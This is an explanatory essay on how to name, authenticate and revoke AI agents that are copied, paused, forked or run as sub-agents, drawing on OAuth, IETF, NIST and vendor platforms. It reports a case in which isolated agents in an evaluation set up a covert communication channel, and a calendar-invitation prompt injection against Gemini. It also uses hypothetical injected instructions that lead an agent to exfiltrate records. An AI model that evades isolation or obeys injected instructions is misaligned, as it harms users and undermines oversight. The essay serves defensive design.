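# How to identify AI agents that are short-lived, copied, paused or run by other agents

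## What is being identified when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model, usually a large language model, decides what to do next and acts through tools, for example by searching files, running code, sending messages or calling other companies' services. Agent identification covers the names, proofs and records that let other people and systems tell which agent is acting, for whom, and with what permission. Nearly all of its methods come from two older practices, logging people in and managing access for ordinary server software. Both assume that the person or software being identified lasts. A person keeps the same fingerprints for life, and a payroll server may keep its name for years.

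AI agents are often short-lived. The identity risk group at the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, meant to extend its existing risk framework to agents but ended up writing a separate one, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* (November 2026). An agent has no fixed location, it may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and its operator can copy it at scale. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, add that many agents by default remember nothing from one interaction to the next, which leaves little to base a lasting identity on.

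### One job from start to finish

Suppose Ines, a programmer at a billing company, asks a coding assistant to fix a bug that makes some invoices one cent too high. The model and the deployment both exist before she makes the request. The model is the trained network that produces the assistant's outputs, and thousands of unrelated products may also use it. The deployment is the assistant as her company configured it, with its model, instructions, tools and permissions.

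Ines's request makes the agent platform (the software and the operator that start, supervise and end agents) start instance A. An instance is one running agent with its own state, beginning and end. The request also opens a session, the continuous piece of work that all the later steps belong to. At this point, "the coding assistant", "Ines's session" and "A" all lead to the same running program, so nobody has to choose among them.

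A then starts three sub-agents to do parts of its task. One searches the logs, one reads the rounding code, and one writes a test that reproduces the fault. The session now contains four instances. When the log searcher queries the company's database, the requester could correctly be described as the log searcher, A, the coding assistant in general, or Ines. The database's access rules may lead to a different decision for each.

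By five o'clock A has two plausible fixes. The platform saves a snapshot, a copy of A's state from which it can restart an agent. It then forks A, ending it and starting two instances, A1 and A2, from the snapshot. A1 rewrites the rounding function, while A2 changes how the database stores amounts. Both remember Ines's request and, unless the platform prevents it, both hold whatever keys and passes A held. The test writer that A started is still running. A no longer exists, but A1 and A2 each have a record of having started the test writer. It matters in practice which of them is its parent, because something has to receive the test.

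A2's fix fails, and the platform ends A2. A1's fix works, but it affects live invoices and needs approval from Ines, who has gone home. The platform saves A1's state to a file and shuts the process down. Overnight the session and the file still exist, but no instance is running. On Wednesday morning Ines approves the fix, and the platform loads the file on a different machine, where the deployment now uses a newer model. The session is the same, but the process, machine and model are different. Whether the deployment is the same depends on whether a change of model makes a new one. One could say that A1 has resumed, or that a successor has taken over A1's saved state. The agent applies the fix and ends. On Thursday a customer complains about a wrong invoice, and somebody asks which agent did it.

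Otsuka and colleagues sort non-human identities into four kinds that cover much of this story: the model, the agent (the configured deployment), the workload or running process, and the delegated identity (authority that comes from a person or organisation). They argue that mixing these up leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. Two deployments of the same trained weights are the same model, however differently they behave, and one configuration may run as thousands of processes. The scheme works well for Tuesday afternoon, but it is less useful for Tuesday night, when Ines's task has no process, or for the fork, where two processes share one past.

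### Names, proofs and permissions

An identifier is a name that picks out one thing within a stated scope. "A1", for example, works only inside Ines's platform. An identifier alone doesn't prove who is using it. Amazon's terms require shopping agents to identify themselves with a snippet of text in their web requests, and Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse, which sends no such snippet. But any program can send one. *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, compares the rule to asking visitors to state their names at a door that nobody watches.

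A credential is something an agent presents to prove an identity or a permission, such as a key, a certificate or a token. *WIMSE Interim* (2026), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, summarizes a June 2026 talk in which the editors of a draft on agents distinguished credentials from identifiers. According to the summary, identifiers are the foundation, but the checks rely on credentials, which prove cryptographically that the presenter owns the identifier.

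The two checks are authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization, which determines whether that requester may do this particular thing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates them because they fail differently. An agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. Proof that A1 is Ines's coding assistant, for example, would not settle whether it may alter live invoices.

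Authentication is also much further along than authorization. At a webinar in November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated how well existing public infrastructure answers the questions a government service should ask before it lets an agent act. Eichholtzer rated it strong at authenticating the person who approves the action and partial at establishing on whose behalf the agent acts. The means to confirm that a specific action falls within the agent's authority are still "to be built", as Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reported.

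Four pieces of existing technology come up in almost every proposal.

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one application access to data held in another without handing over a password. The application that asks for access is the client. It has a client identifier, which it usually gets by registering with an authorization server, the service that checks requests for access. If the user agrees, that server issues an access token, a time-limited credential that other services accept as proof of permission. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that an agent using external services is acting as a client application, so established OAuth practices carry over as a starting point. In the example, the platform is the client, and its token might allow changes to one code repository for one hour.

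A private key and its public key are a matched pair of numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. The owner can sign a message with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check the signature without learning the private key.

Key binding combines the two. Anyone who has an ordinary access token can use it. A bound token works only for a requester that also signs with a particular private key, so a thief can't use a copied token unless they also have the key, for example from a snapshot that contains both. Binding also makes names and proofs harder to separate. IETF's *minutes interim 2025 oauth 06* (2025) records one participant saying that a bound key becomes an implicit client identifier, and that his side already used long-lived keys that way. Another objected that many systems need a stable name and also need to replace their keys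 regularly. If the key is the name, a client that replaces its key appears to be a new client.

Workload identity is an identity that a running program gets based on evidence about where and how it runs. The IETF's WIMSE group, which works on it, defines a workload in its charter as "a running instance of software executing for a specific purpose". An attester inspects the program, checking for example which machine and container it runs in, and signs a statement about it. The program then receives a short-lived credential, so nobody has to store a password inside it. The IETF's draft on *workload identity practices* describes an industry-wide move in this direction, with programs exchanging credentials from the platform they run on for access tokens elsewhere. Otsuka and colleagues point out that workload identity authenticates the container and not the content. It can prove that Wednesday's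 process is a genuine process of Ines's platform, but not what that process will do next.

### Four reasons to identify an agent

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, the identity consultant Heather Flanagan (2026) starts by asking why anyone wants to identify an agent, whereas standards discussions tend to start with mechanisms. She concludes that different reasons call for very different information, and that some may not require identification at all. Her reasons include settling liability, keeping out malicious requests, and giving agents a more efficient service than a page built for people. Four purposes matter most for the problems that short-lived and copied agents raise.

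Before granting permission for an action, the service that hosts the company's code must check what the requester may do, to which files, until when, and whether the authority comes from somebody entitled to give it. It may not need to distinguish A1 from A2. It may not need Ines's name either, since, as Flanagan points out, establishing that an agent has authority does not necessarily require knowing who granted it. If sub-agents are involved, the service may also need an actor chain, the record inside a token of which agent acts for whom and through which earlier agents.

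Attributing a past action needs far more detail. To answer Thursday's complaint, an investigator has to find the one instance that changed the invoice, and then its instructions, its state and the model it was running on at that moment. That takes a trace, meaning linked records of the steps that carried out one request across several programs. Even with a perfect trace, there can be two answers to who was responsible. @IT's *「48ドルの返金が4800ドルに」* (2026) describes a hypothetical case that Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation presented at a conference in Tokyo in September 2026. A customer-service agent refunds $4,800 on a $48 order. The order data correctly held "4800 cents", but the model dropped the unit when it called the refund tool. Jones asked the audience who was to blame: the team, the runtime, the model, or the tools and data. Most hands went up for the team. Jones answered that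 the model did it and the team has to take the consequences. Attribution therefore has to identify both the cause and the accountable owner, and an identifier for the instance can lead to them only if someone has kept the records that connect it to both.

Stopping an agent means finding and disabling everything that can still act. Suppose that on Tuesday at half past five the company discovers that A was working from a poisoned bug report. A has already ended, but someone still has to find A1, A2, the test writer and the snapshot, and revoke their credentials, making them invalid before they would have expired. That person needs a record of which agents and snapshots came from A, and a list of live credentials. DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is* observes that if several agents share one account, the company can only turn them all off together. Sharing is common. Otsuka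 and colleagues cite figures in which 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as separate holders of an identity.

Counting agents requires a rule for what counts as one agent, but it doesn't require naming them. Ines's job involved one deployment, one session, two models and six instances (A, three sub-agents, A1 and A2), or seven if the process that started on Wednesday was a new instance. No more than four instances existed at the same time. The rule matters when the numbers describe an incident. Fiske's example was the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents during a security evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but set up a communication channel, and around 700 that joined in. How many agents that is depends on whether a copied or restarted agent counts as a new one.

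Using one detailed identifier for all four purposes, such as a unique label on every instance, would be convenient but could compromise the user's privacy. Flanagan's main worry is that different services could use information exchanged to establish trust in an agent to link the activities of the person behind it. An agent's requests can reveal more than browsing does because they may include the user's aims and constraints. Her example is a person who needs a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Nobody involved in the transaction needs all of this information. An identifier that follows an agent from service to service would help both investigators and data brokers.

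### Software and instance at the IETF

The OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session at IETF 127, the standards meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. By Flanagan's account, it included a discussion of what people have been assuming about OAuth client identifiers. She writes that people who work on these standards have not always made clear whether an identifier refers to a program or to one running copy of it. This did little harm for most of OAuth's history, because a client was typically one long-lived server that somebody had set up by hand. But with Ines's assistant, one client identifier covers A, A1, A2 and everything the platform is running for other users at the same time.

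Flanagan describes a discussion but reports no decision. She asks what a service needs to know when it deals with a sub-agent that another agent created. She says that many of the questions one might ask are not strictly about identity, and that not every party to a transaction needs the answers. She suspects that deciding when to use the available mechanisms, and what information to send through them, will be at least as hard as building them.

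At a WIMSE meeting in July 2025, a participant asked for the group's architecture draft to separate identity as a logical concept from identity as a specific instance. A presenter at the same meeting called the word "agent" ill-defined, according to the IETF's minutes. In July 2026, the draft's editor listed "workload vs workload instance" among his updates, according to the IETF's notes of that month's meeting. George Fletcher told the OAuth group in June 2026 that he had found 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months. Another participant complained that people were using "AI agent" and "instance" for the same thing, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), which also record Fletcher's count.

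One of the more developed proposals, *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), addresses the case where a single client identifier stands for a platform running many agents at once. It adds an attested identifier for each instance to the tokens. The proposal is an individual draft from July 2026, not an agreed standard, and it expires in January 2027. McGuinness gives the reason for the added identifier in a separate essay, *client instances are actors not new clients*: if a token names only the client, an investigator cannot tell from it which running copy made a call, with what key and on whose authority.

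That is persuasive for Thursday's complaint, but "instance" still needs a definite meaning. McGuinness's draft defines it as a specific agent session, task execution or runtime. These three coincide when a job starts and finishes in one process, but they don't in Ines's job. If the instance is the session, then A1 and A2 are one instance, and so are Tuesday's agent and Wednesday's. If it is the runtime, all of these are different instances. The draft's flexibility probably makes it easier for existing platforms to adopt, but two platforms could both comply and still disagree about whether the same agent came back in the morning. Somebody has to decide whether a name belongs to the kind of agent, the deployment, the session or the instance, and write that decision down.

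### When ordinary workload identity is enough

If agents are just programs, they may need nothing beyond the workload identity that programs already have. Several people at the IETF hold roughly this view. Pieter Kasselman, one of WIMSE's chairs, told the June 2026 meeting that agents are workloads. The draft he was presenting, *AI-Auth* (2026), builds on that premise and is an attempt to use only existing standards. When the editors asked WIMSE in July to adopt the draft, most speakers were in favor, but one objected that it conflated definitions. Another doubted that every agent is a workload, and asked about an agent that has only a client identifier and a secret.

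DataRobot, which sells software for building and running agents, proposes a test to apply case by case. Its post is undated and promotional and gives no data on how often real systems pass, but the reasoning is sound without that data. Workload identity is enough when three conditions hold.

The first is that each agent corresponds to exactly one workload. An attester confirms the identity of a process, so its statement identifies an agent only if that process contains no other agent and the agent runs nowhere else. If Ines's three sub-agents run inside A's process, the attester detects a single program, and all four agents share its identity.

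An authoritative register must also list which agents exist and what they are. Workload identity can show that a process is genuine, but the register has to record that the process is, for example, the coding assistant, along with who owns it and what it is for. DataRobot says that without a register, one can reason only about individual processes, not about the population of agents.

Finally, the identity needs continuity. It has to survive restarts, pauses and moves between machines, so that the agent that resumes can be proved to be the one that stopped. A1 needs this proof because Ines approved the plan of one particular agent, and Wednesday's process has to show that it is entitled to carry out that plan. An ordinary web server rarely needs it, because its copies are interchangeable.

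Many agents would meet the conditions for relying on workload identity alone. An agent that reconciles accounts every night, runs alone in its own container, is listed in the company's register and restarts under the same name needs no additional identity, and adding one would only create more to maintain. DataRobot argues that when the conditions aren't met, an agent needs its own identity above the workload's, which stays the same as processes start and stop.

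The conditions don't all fail in the same way, though. An extra layer doesn't fix a missing register, because the layer would need a register too. DataRobot's wording of the continuity condition assumes that one agent goes down and one comes back. After the fork, A1 and A2 could each present flawless evidence of descent from A, so both would pass the test, and it still wouldn't determine which of them should keep A's name and permissions. None of the three conditions covers the model either, so Wednesday's agent could satisfy them all and still decide differently from Tuesday's, with the same name and the same access to live invoices.

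## Should an identifier name the kind of agent, the deployment, the session or the instance?

When Ines's log searcher queries the company database, the database's owners could identify it by its instance, its session, its deployment or the kind of agent it is. The kind of agent is the product, in this case a coding assistant that a vendor sells to many companies.

| | Kind of agent | Deployment | Session | Instance |
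|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a service can permit | Access that would be safe for every customer's copy | What this company lets its assistant do | What this job needs | What this copy needs, such as reading logs |
| What it can attribute an action to | The vendor's product | The company's configuration and its owner | The job and whoever asked for it | The copy that made the call |
| What it can throttle | All customers together | The whole company | One runaway job | One runaway copy, though the job can start more |
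| What it can stop | The product everywhere | The assistant for all staff | One job with all its copies | One copy, while the others carry on |
| New records for Ines's job | None | None | One | Six or seven |
| What it reveals about the user | Which product they use | Usually their employer | Which requests belong to the same job | How the agents divided the job, and more if the name includes the session or the user |

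Control gets more precise as identifiers narrow from the kind of agent to the instance, but instance identifiers don't suit every purpose. If each instance is allowed 100 queries an hour, a job that starts six copies can make 600, so a limit on load has to apply to the session or the deployment. Permissions that an administrator sets in advance also need a lasting name, because nobody can write a rule for a particular copy before it exists. The main reasons to identify instances are to trace a problem to a particular copy and to stop it in an emergency.

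### The 2024 proposal and what followed

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) is an early proposal to give individual AI instances their own IDs. Chan compares this to aircraft, where an ID can identify one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s. People could use an AI system's ID to find out what they need to know before deciding whether and how to engage with it. Chan thought IDs were most warranted for systems that could have large effects, for example by making financial transactions or contacting real people.

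Chan's example of an instance was one chat session with Anthropic's Claude 3. For a simple chatbot, the conversation and the copy of the model that answers are close enough that one ID will do for both. In Ines's job, an ID for the conversation would be a session identifier, and every copy that worked on it would share that ID.

People who write login and access standards have done much of the later work. South began the OpenID Foundation's white paper in April 2025, ten months after Chan's proposal. McGuinness's drafts for naming running copies inside OAuth tokens and a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in 2026. The purpose has shifted somewhat. Chan wanted to inform strangers who meet an AI system, whereas the newer work mostly helps companies control and audit agents they have chosen to use. NIST's concept paper initially left out external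 agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones a stranger would most want to look up.

### A valid token and 80,000 stolen records

McGuinness makes the most detailed case for instance identifiers in *OAuth registers clients. Agent platforms run instances*, using a hypothetical breach at a company that uses a vendor-hosted agent called planner-agent. At 14:32 a copy of planner-agent, acting for an employee named Alice, calls the customer-records service and sends 80,000 records to an outside address. Every check passes, because Alice approved the access, the token is valid, the vendor registered the client, and the caller holds the right private key. A data-leak monitoring system detects the breach hours later.

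From the log, investigators can confirm that the token had not expired, that it belonged to planner-agent acting for Alice, that it allowed reading customer records, and that the key matched. They cannot find out:

- which of the vendor's thousands of running copies made the call
- whether that copy was working in a session that Alice had authorized, or was a background sub-agent using a stored token
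- whether another copy had started it, and which one
- whether the same attack has reached the vendor's other customers
- whether anything short of shutting down planner-agent for every customer would stop it

The last gap could be the most damaging. In McGuinness's story, the vendor can't tell which copy acted because its internal logs don't show this for OAuth calls. The vendor can cut off this one customer only through a coordinated change of credentials, and days pass while it investigates the others.

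With instance identifiers, the token would name the copy that made the call, search-sub-92ae, and the copy that started it, planner-7f3c. The security team could then ask whoever vouches for the vendor's copies to stop vouching for search-sub-92ae, and leave its parent and everything else running. (In this essay an instance is strictly the running program. McGuinness excludes user sessions, although his July draft allows an instance to be one.)

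The two names would fill the first and third gaps. They would help less with the fourth, whether other customers are in danger, because that depends on how the attack worked. If someone gave a malicious document to one copy, stopping that copy may be enough. If the flaw is in planner-agent's instructions, every copy has it, and revoking search-sub-92ae removes only one of thousands. An investigator would still have to find the cause before deciding how much to shut down.

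McGuinness also acknowledges that naming the copy does not prevent the theft. A compromised copy can keep acting until the statement vouching for it expires, and tokens it already holds stay valid until they expire, unless the service checks for revocation in real time. He also asks readers whether the story overdramatizes a problem that vendors have already solved internally. They may well have solved part of it, since by his account one Slack app can use a single client identifier across thousands of workspaces, and Slack tells the installations apart with its own identifiers.

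Even so, a vendor's private identifiers don't help a customer who sees only the token, so the case for putting an instance name in the token is strongest when one company runs the agent and another has to investigate it. Ines's company runs its own platform and could probably trace A1 from its own logs, if it keeps them.

### Registering every copy as a client

A platform could instead use OAuth's ordinary registration and make every container, worker and sub-agent a separate client. McGuinness rejects this, partly because of the number of registrations it would require. He estimates that 1,000 hosted agents, each starting five short-lived sub-agents a day, would generate roughly 1.8 million registrations a year (1,000 × 5 × 365 = 1,825,000). If the 1,000 parent agents also restarted under new names each day, the total would be 2.19 million.

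An ordinary database could handle the rate of about one registration every 17 seconds. The bigger problem is that dead entries accumulate. If each sub-agent lives for ten minutes, about 35 are running at any moment, so after a year the register holds 35 live entries and 1.8 million dead ones. Each client registration also includes a credential, permitted return addresses and a policy, and the system is designed for an administrator to monitor each one. An administrator can't do that for a sub-agent that stopped running before they opened its entry.

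His other objections would apply even if storage were free. A service that has assessed planner-agent as a product would face thousands of unfamiliar clients, with no sign that they belong together. Registration would also treat the copy doing the work as if it were the application the user approved. When Alice agreed to let planner-agent read customer records, search-sub-92ae didn't exist yet, so she could not have approved it.

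McGuinness would register the product once, list in that registration who may vouch for its copies, and put each copy's name in the token. Logs would still have to store the 1.8 million names, but the names would expire on their own, and nobody would have to approve or delete them one at a time.

### Lasting names or fresh ones

NIST's cybersecurity center sought public comment on this choice from February to 2 April 2026. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asked whether the metadata in an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task. It also asked whether an identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries, and how anyone would enforce that.

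*Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), by the digital identity software company SpruceID, recommends combining a long-lived identity that belongs to an organization with permissions that last only for a task or session. The identity would record who owns the agent, the hardware and software it runs on, and a chain of delegation back to a legally responsible person. An auditor could then follow one agent for years, even if its permissions changed daily.

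The proposal suits an agent with an ongoing job. For Ines's assistant, the result depends on how the platform arranges its processes, because SpruceID attaches the identity to the environment the agent runs in. If A and its sub-agents share one environment, they share one identity, as they would under workload identity. If each has its own container, the platform issues several identities that are meant to be persistent but last only minutes. Tying identity to specific hardware is also a problem on Wednesday, when the job continues on a different machine. Adding a separate number for each execution under the lasting name would distinguish the copies. SpruceID doesn't propose this, but its scheme doesn't rule it out.

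Security engineer Ryan Hurst argues in *From Persistent to Ephemeral*, a post on his blog Unmitigated Risk, that agents should get a new identity for every task. An orchestrator (the software that starts and directs agents) would check each new agent, issue it an identity for one task and one user, and let the identity expire when the task ends. Agents then couldn't build up permissions from one task to the next.

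Hurst's main example is an attack that researchers at Tel Aviv University demonstrated on Google's Gemini assistant. The attacker hides instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asks for a summary of the day, Gemini reads the invitation and the instructions enter its memory. Days later, the user types "thanks" in an unrelated conversation, and the assistant switches on devices in the user's home.

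The attack is a good reason to separate one task's memory from another's, but a weaker reason to issue new identities. If Wednesday's agent gets a new identity but loads Tuesday's memory, it loads the hidden instructions too. The new identity helps only by limiting what the agent may do when those instructions take effect. Hurst also wants proper boundaries between sessions, and in this example those boundaries provide most of the protection.

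Short-lived identities are also harder to operate. Mark Novak, commenting under Hurst's post, pointed out that each one needs a newly certified key, so the certifying service must be almost always available. If it fails, no new agent can start work. He suggested "six-nines reliability", which is 99.9999%, or about half a minute of downtime a year.

*AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026), a guest article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, proposes giving each instance a unique identity that is assigned when it starts and is never reused. The name records which orchestrator created the instance, which task it serves and which copy it is. Administrators could revoke one token, all of an agent's tokens, all the tokens for a task, or everything along a chain of delegation. A name for a single instance can therefore still support broader controls, as long as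 it also records the larger units to which the instance belongs.

Artis imagines 100 agents running at once, each completing 1,000 two-minute tasks a day. Giving every run a new identity would create 100,000 identities a day, or 36.5 million a year, twenty times McGuinness's figure. But 1,000 two-minute tasks take more than 33 hours, so an agent that runs them one after another can complete at most 720 a day. That would still create about 26 million identities a year. Artis calls the design production-ready but reports no measurements from a working system.

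*No AI Agent Without Identity (Part 2)*, from a series on managing agents in companies, proposes a layered identity in which each agent has a stable entry in the company directory and a temporary identity for each run, with every log record linked to both. It compares an agent with an employee who has two sessions open under one account. Both sessions belong to the same employee, but the company still needs to tell their actions apart. The stable entry belongs to the deployment, so the same helper software would appear once as "IntranetHelper" and again as "WebChatbot", since the two have different tools, audiences and risks.

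This avoids filling the directory with dead entries, and a company can introduce it in stages. The article recommends starting with the stable entries, which it rates as the biggest single improvement for low to medium effort. It gives no data for that rating, but the rating seems sound for a company whose agents currently borrow employees' accounts. The next stage is to link each run to its entry, and the last is to keep detailed records of context and policy for high-risk actions.

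The article's two layers are not enough for Ines, because the temporary layer combines the runtime, session and context. The definition of an instance in McGuinness's July draft has the same ambiguity. A job that forks and then sleeps overnight needs three separate names, for the deployment, the session and the instance, and a record that links them.

### NIST's ten tenets

NIST got around 650 emailed responses to its concept paper, according to Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its identity program. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that he told the Authenticate 2026 conference more respondents wanted standards to evolve than to change radically. NIST has leaned the same way. In an August post based on the comments, it said many of the problems have plagued identity management for decades.

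It followed this on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), a post by Booth and three colleagues that sets out ten tenets. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat every agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the risks are higher. The agent's permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try. Its actions should be recorded in a log that it cannot alter and that reveals any tampering.

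On that account, NIST's position is close to SpruceID's, with an accountable identity and temporary access. But "every agent" could mean every deployment or every instance. Accountability fits a deployment because it has an owner, while traceability to a launcher fits an instance because something launches each copy. A company could give its coding assistant one identity, or give A1 and A2 one each, and claim to have followed the summary either way.

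The tenets are guidance for systems that mostly don't exist yet. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them, Biometric Update reports, and it plans laboratory demonstrations followed by a practice guide with example designs. The project has also widened since February to include consumer agents. (NIST now calls AI "super intelligence", following a September 2026 executive order, so the project's title refers to "SI" agents.)

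### Testing a rule of thumb

One simple rule is to name the smallest unit that someone must be able to blame or stop separately. This works well for many agents. The nightly accounts agent from the previous section needs a single name, because nobody would want to stop only part of it. A public chatbot that only answers questions probably needs only session names, because a complaint will be about a particular conversation. Ines's assistant needs instance names, because the platform had to end A2 while A1 kept running.

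The rule also explains why two parties may want different names for the same request. The service that hosts the company's code may only need to stop Ines's job, while her company needs to know that A1, rather than A2 or the test writer, made the change.

An instance name is less useful when one process serves many users, which McGuinness notes can happen. Suppose the platform runs Ines's job and her colleague Omar's in the same process to save money. Hidden instructions in a file in Omar's job lead the agent to change invoices using Ines's permissions. The instance name covers both jobs, so stopping the instance ends Ines's work along with Omar's. Someone needs to stop only part of the process, but an attester that checks whole processes can't single out that part.

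Recording the user next to the instance, as McGuinness's tokens do, helps in simpler cases. In this case the record would point to Ines, whose permissions the agent used, although the cause was in Omar's file. When two jobs share memory, no naming scheme can reliably separate them. The platform has to keep their memories apart, preferably by running them in separate processes, before it can name them separately.

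Assigning blame and stopping agents can also require identifiers for different units. After the poisoned bug report, the company has to blame A, which has already ended, and stop everything that came from it. On Tuesday night, Ines's manager may want to cancel the job before morning. No instance is running then, so the only thing left to cancel is the session with its saved file.

"Must" is the hardest part of the rule to apply because it requires predicting what will go wrong, and nobody knows in advance which sub-agent out of thousands will export a customer table. Investigators can group fine records into coarse ones later if each record notes its session and deployment, but they can't split a coarse record if nobody wrote down the difference. So where an agent can do serious damage, it makes sense to name units one level finer than anyone needs today. Chan's test of large effects on the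 world is a reasonable way to choose those agents, and harmless chatbots wouldn't need the extra records.

### What identifiers give away

More detailed identifiers can increase linkability, the privacy risk that worried Flanagan. Linkability means somebody can tell that two requests came from the same person, agent or job, even without knowing who the person is.

Some proposed identifiers reveal a lot to any service that receives them. Hurst's sample identifier contains the company's name, the user's name and a session number. McGuinness's sample token for a hotel search names the user (Alice), the sub-agent doing the search and the planner that started it. Suppose the same planner also starts a sub-agent to order medicine from a pharmacy. Even if both tokens left out Alice's name, the hotel and the pharmacy could compare records, find the planner's identifier, planner-7f3c, in each, and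 conclude that one person's agent had dealt with both.

An instance name isn't necessarily worse for privacy than a lasting one. A lasting name links everything the agent does for as long as the name exists, whereas a random number that a platform uses for one short task and never again links very little. The risk from a lasting name depends on how many people share it. If 500 programmers use one coding assistant, its deployment name hides each of them among the others. But the lasting name of an agent that works for one person practically identifies that person, so NIST's move into consumer agents makes this risk more pressing. The privacy risk of fine-grained identifiers comes mainly from their links to the parent agent, the session and the user, which are also what make them useful to investigators.

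Technical measures can hide some of those links from outsiders. SpruceID lists pairwise identifiers among the features of its digital wallets. An agent with these uses a different identifier for each service, so the hotel and the pharmacy can't match their records by identifier. SpruceID also supports selective disclosure, which lets a credential's holder reveal only the facts a service needs, and ways to check whether a credential is still valid without reporting each use to its issuer. These measures can't stop services from linking requests that include Alice's home address.

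They also make investigation harder. If every service has a different name for the agent, two services that suspect the same culprit can't confirm that it is the same agent. Someone has to keep a table that connects the names, and that table is a detailed history of what Alice's agents did. To save space, *No AI Agent Without Identity (Part 2)* suggests that companies could keep only the latest temporary identities, delete them after a set number of months, or archive them. The first two options would also limit what a thief or a curious manager could find. Regulated companies may have less choice, because they often have to keep such records for years.

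For Ines's job, the code host could sensibly receive an identifier that works only for this job and this service, while her company keeps the record that connects it to A1 and to her. If A1 did something harmful, the code host could block the job at once, but it would have to ask the company which copy was responsible and wait for an answer, as the customer does in the breach McGuinness describes.

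## What do existing agent platforms and registers attach identity to?

Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) all sell services that give an AI agent its own identity, so that it doesn't borrow an employee's account. All three attach that identity to the deployment. If a company deploys one coding assistant and the platform runs ten copies of it, the ten copies share an identity. The services differ in who is responsible for the agent, how many identities a customer can create, and how precisely an administrator can stop a copy that goes wrong.

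### Blueprints, workloads and resource paths

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is part of Entra, the system many companies use to manage staff logins. Microsoft lists it as generally available, although some of its setup screens are still previews. Every agent identity comes from a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. In Microsoft's example, a company adds one blueprint for a sales assistant, and then the North American team, the South American team and the team that sells to startups each deploy their own assistant with its own agent identity. An administrator can disable one team's assistant, or use the blueprint to disable them all.

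The blueprint holds the credentials and uses them to request access tokens for the agent identities under it, which have no passwords or keys of their own. Anyone who stole the credentials could act as any of those agents, so Microsoft recommends a separate blueprint for each trust boundary, a group of systems that a single break-in would expose together. An agent that needs a mailbox can also have a user account, which it can't share with any other agent identity. Microsoft tells customers to give every identity a technical owner, who administers it, and a sponsor, who is accountable for the agent's purpose.

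Microsoft lets several copies of an agent run under one identity at the same time. In its view, separate identities would add work without helping with auditing, access control or accountability. That is reasonable for interchangeable copies, such as those of a web server. It is less convincing for A1 and A2, which shared a past but were carrying out different plans, and in McGuinness's planner-agent breach the investigators were stuck because they had no name for the copy.

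In Entra, an agent gets its own identity if it has a distinct role. In one of Microsoft's examples, a retailer has one agent that checks store inventory, one that compares products and one that looks up suppliers' stock. All three run in the same environment, but each has its own identity because each needs different permissions. On that model, Ines's log searcher and the log searchers in everybody else's jobs could share one lasting identity.

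The sales example and the advice about copies suggest that Microsoft uses "instance" to mean one team's deployment. But Microsoft also recommends a unique identity for each "agent instance" in its best practices, and defines an agent identity as "a specific running instance of an agent" in its guide to logs. Taken literally, either statement would mean that A1 and A2 have separate identities.

When a customer deploys an agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, AgentCore automatically creates a "workload identity" for it, according to AWS's *Understanding workload identities*. Customers who run an agent elsewhere can create one by hand. The identity stays with the deployed agent as copies come and go, and AWS's *Manage workload identities with AgentCore Identity* explains that it doesn't depend on particular infrastructure. AWS's term can also confuse readers who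 know the IETF's work, because WIMSE uses "workload" for one running copy of a program.

Each AWS account has one directory of workload identities. Sessions sit below the identities, and AWS runs each user session in its own small virtual machine, with separate memory and files. AWS is less strict about ownership than Entra. *Understanding the agent identity directory*, from AWS, advises customers to document the purpose and owner of each identity themselves.

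Google assigns an agent an identity when a customer deploys it. The identity is a path containing the customer's organization, the project, the location and the deployed agent's ID. Its format comes from SPIFFE, an open standard for naming software. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, neither the path nor the agent's ID can change. Access rules can refer to the agent by this path. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* presents agents as a new type of account holder, distinct from people. According to Google Cloud, the agent also gets a certificate that proves its identity and lasts 24 hours.

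Google's path ends at the deployed agent, so any copies that serve the same deployment would share the same path. (Google calls the last part of the path the ID of an "Agent Runtime instance", so here too an instance is a deployment.) The path also includes the location, so if Ines's company redeployed the assistant in another region, it would have a different name, even with the same model and instructions.

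### Limits and deletion

These registers have room for a large company's deployments but not for every run. A September 2026 copy of AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives each customer default limits of 11,000 workload identities in each region, 1,000 agents, and 5,000 active sessions in the two main US regions or 2,500 elsewhere. AWS will raise any of these limits on request. A customer can create 20 identities a second. At that rate, a platform that gave every run a permanent identity would reach the 11,000 limit in just over nine minutes.

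Microsoft's tightest limit is 250 agent identities per blueprint. It applies to agent platforms made by other companies when they use their own permissions rather than those of a signed-in user. Microsoft's own platforms, Foundry and Copilot Studio, are exempt.

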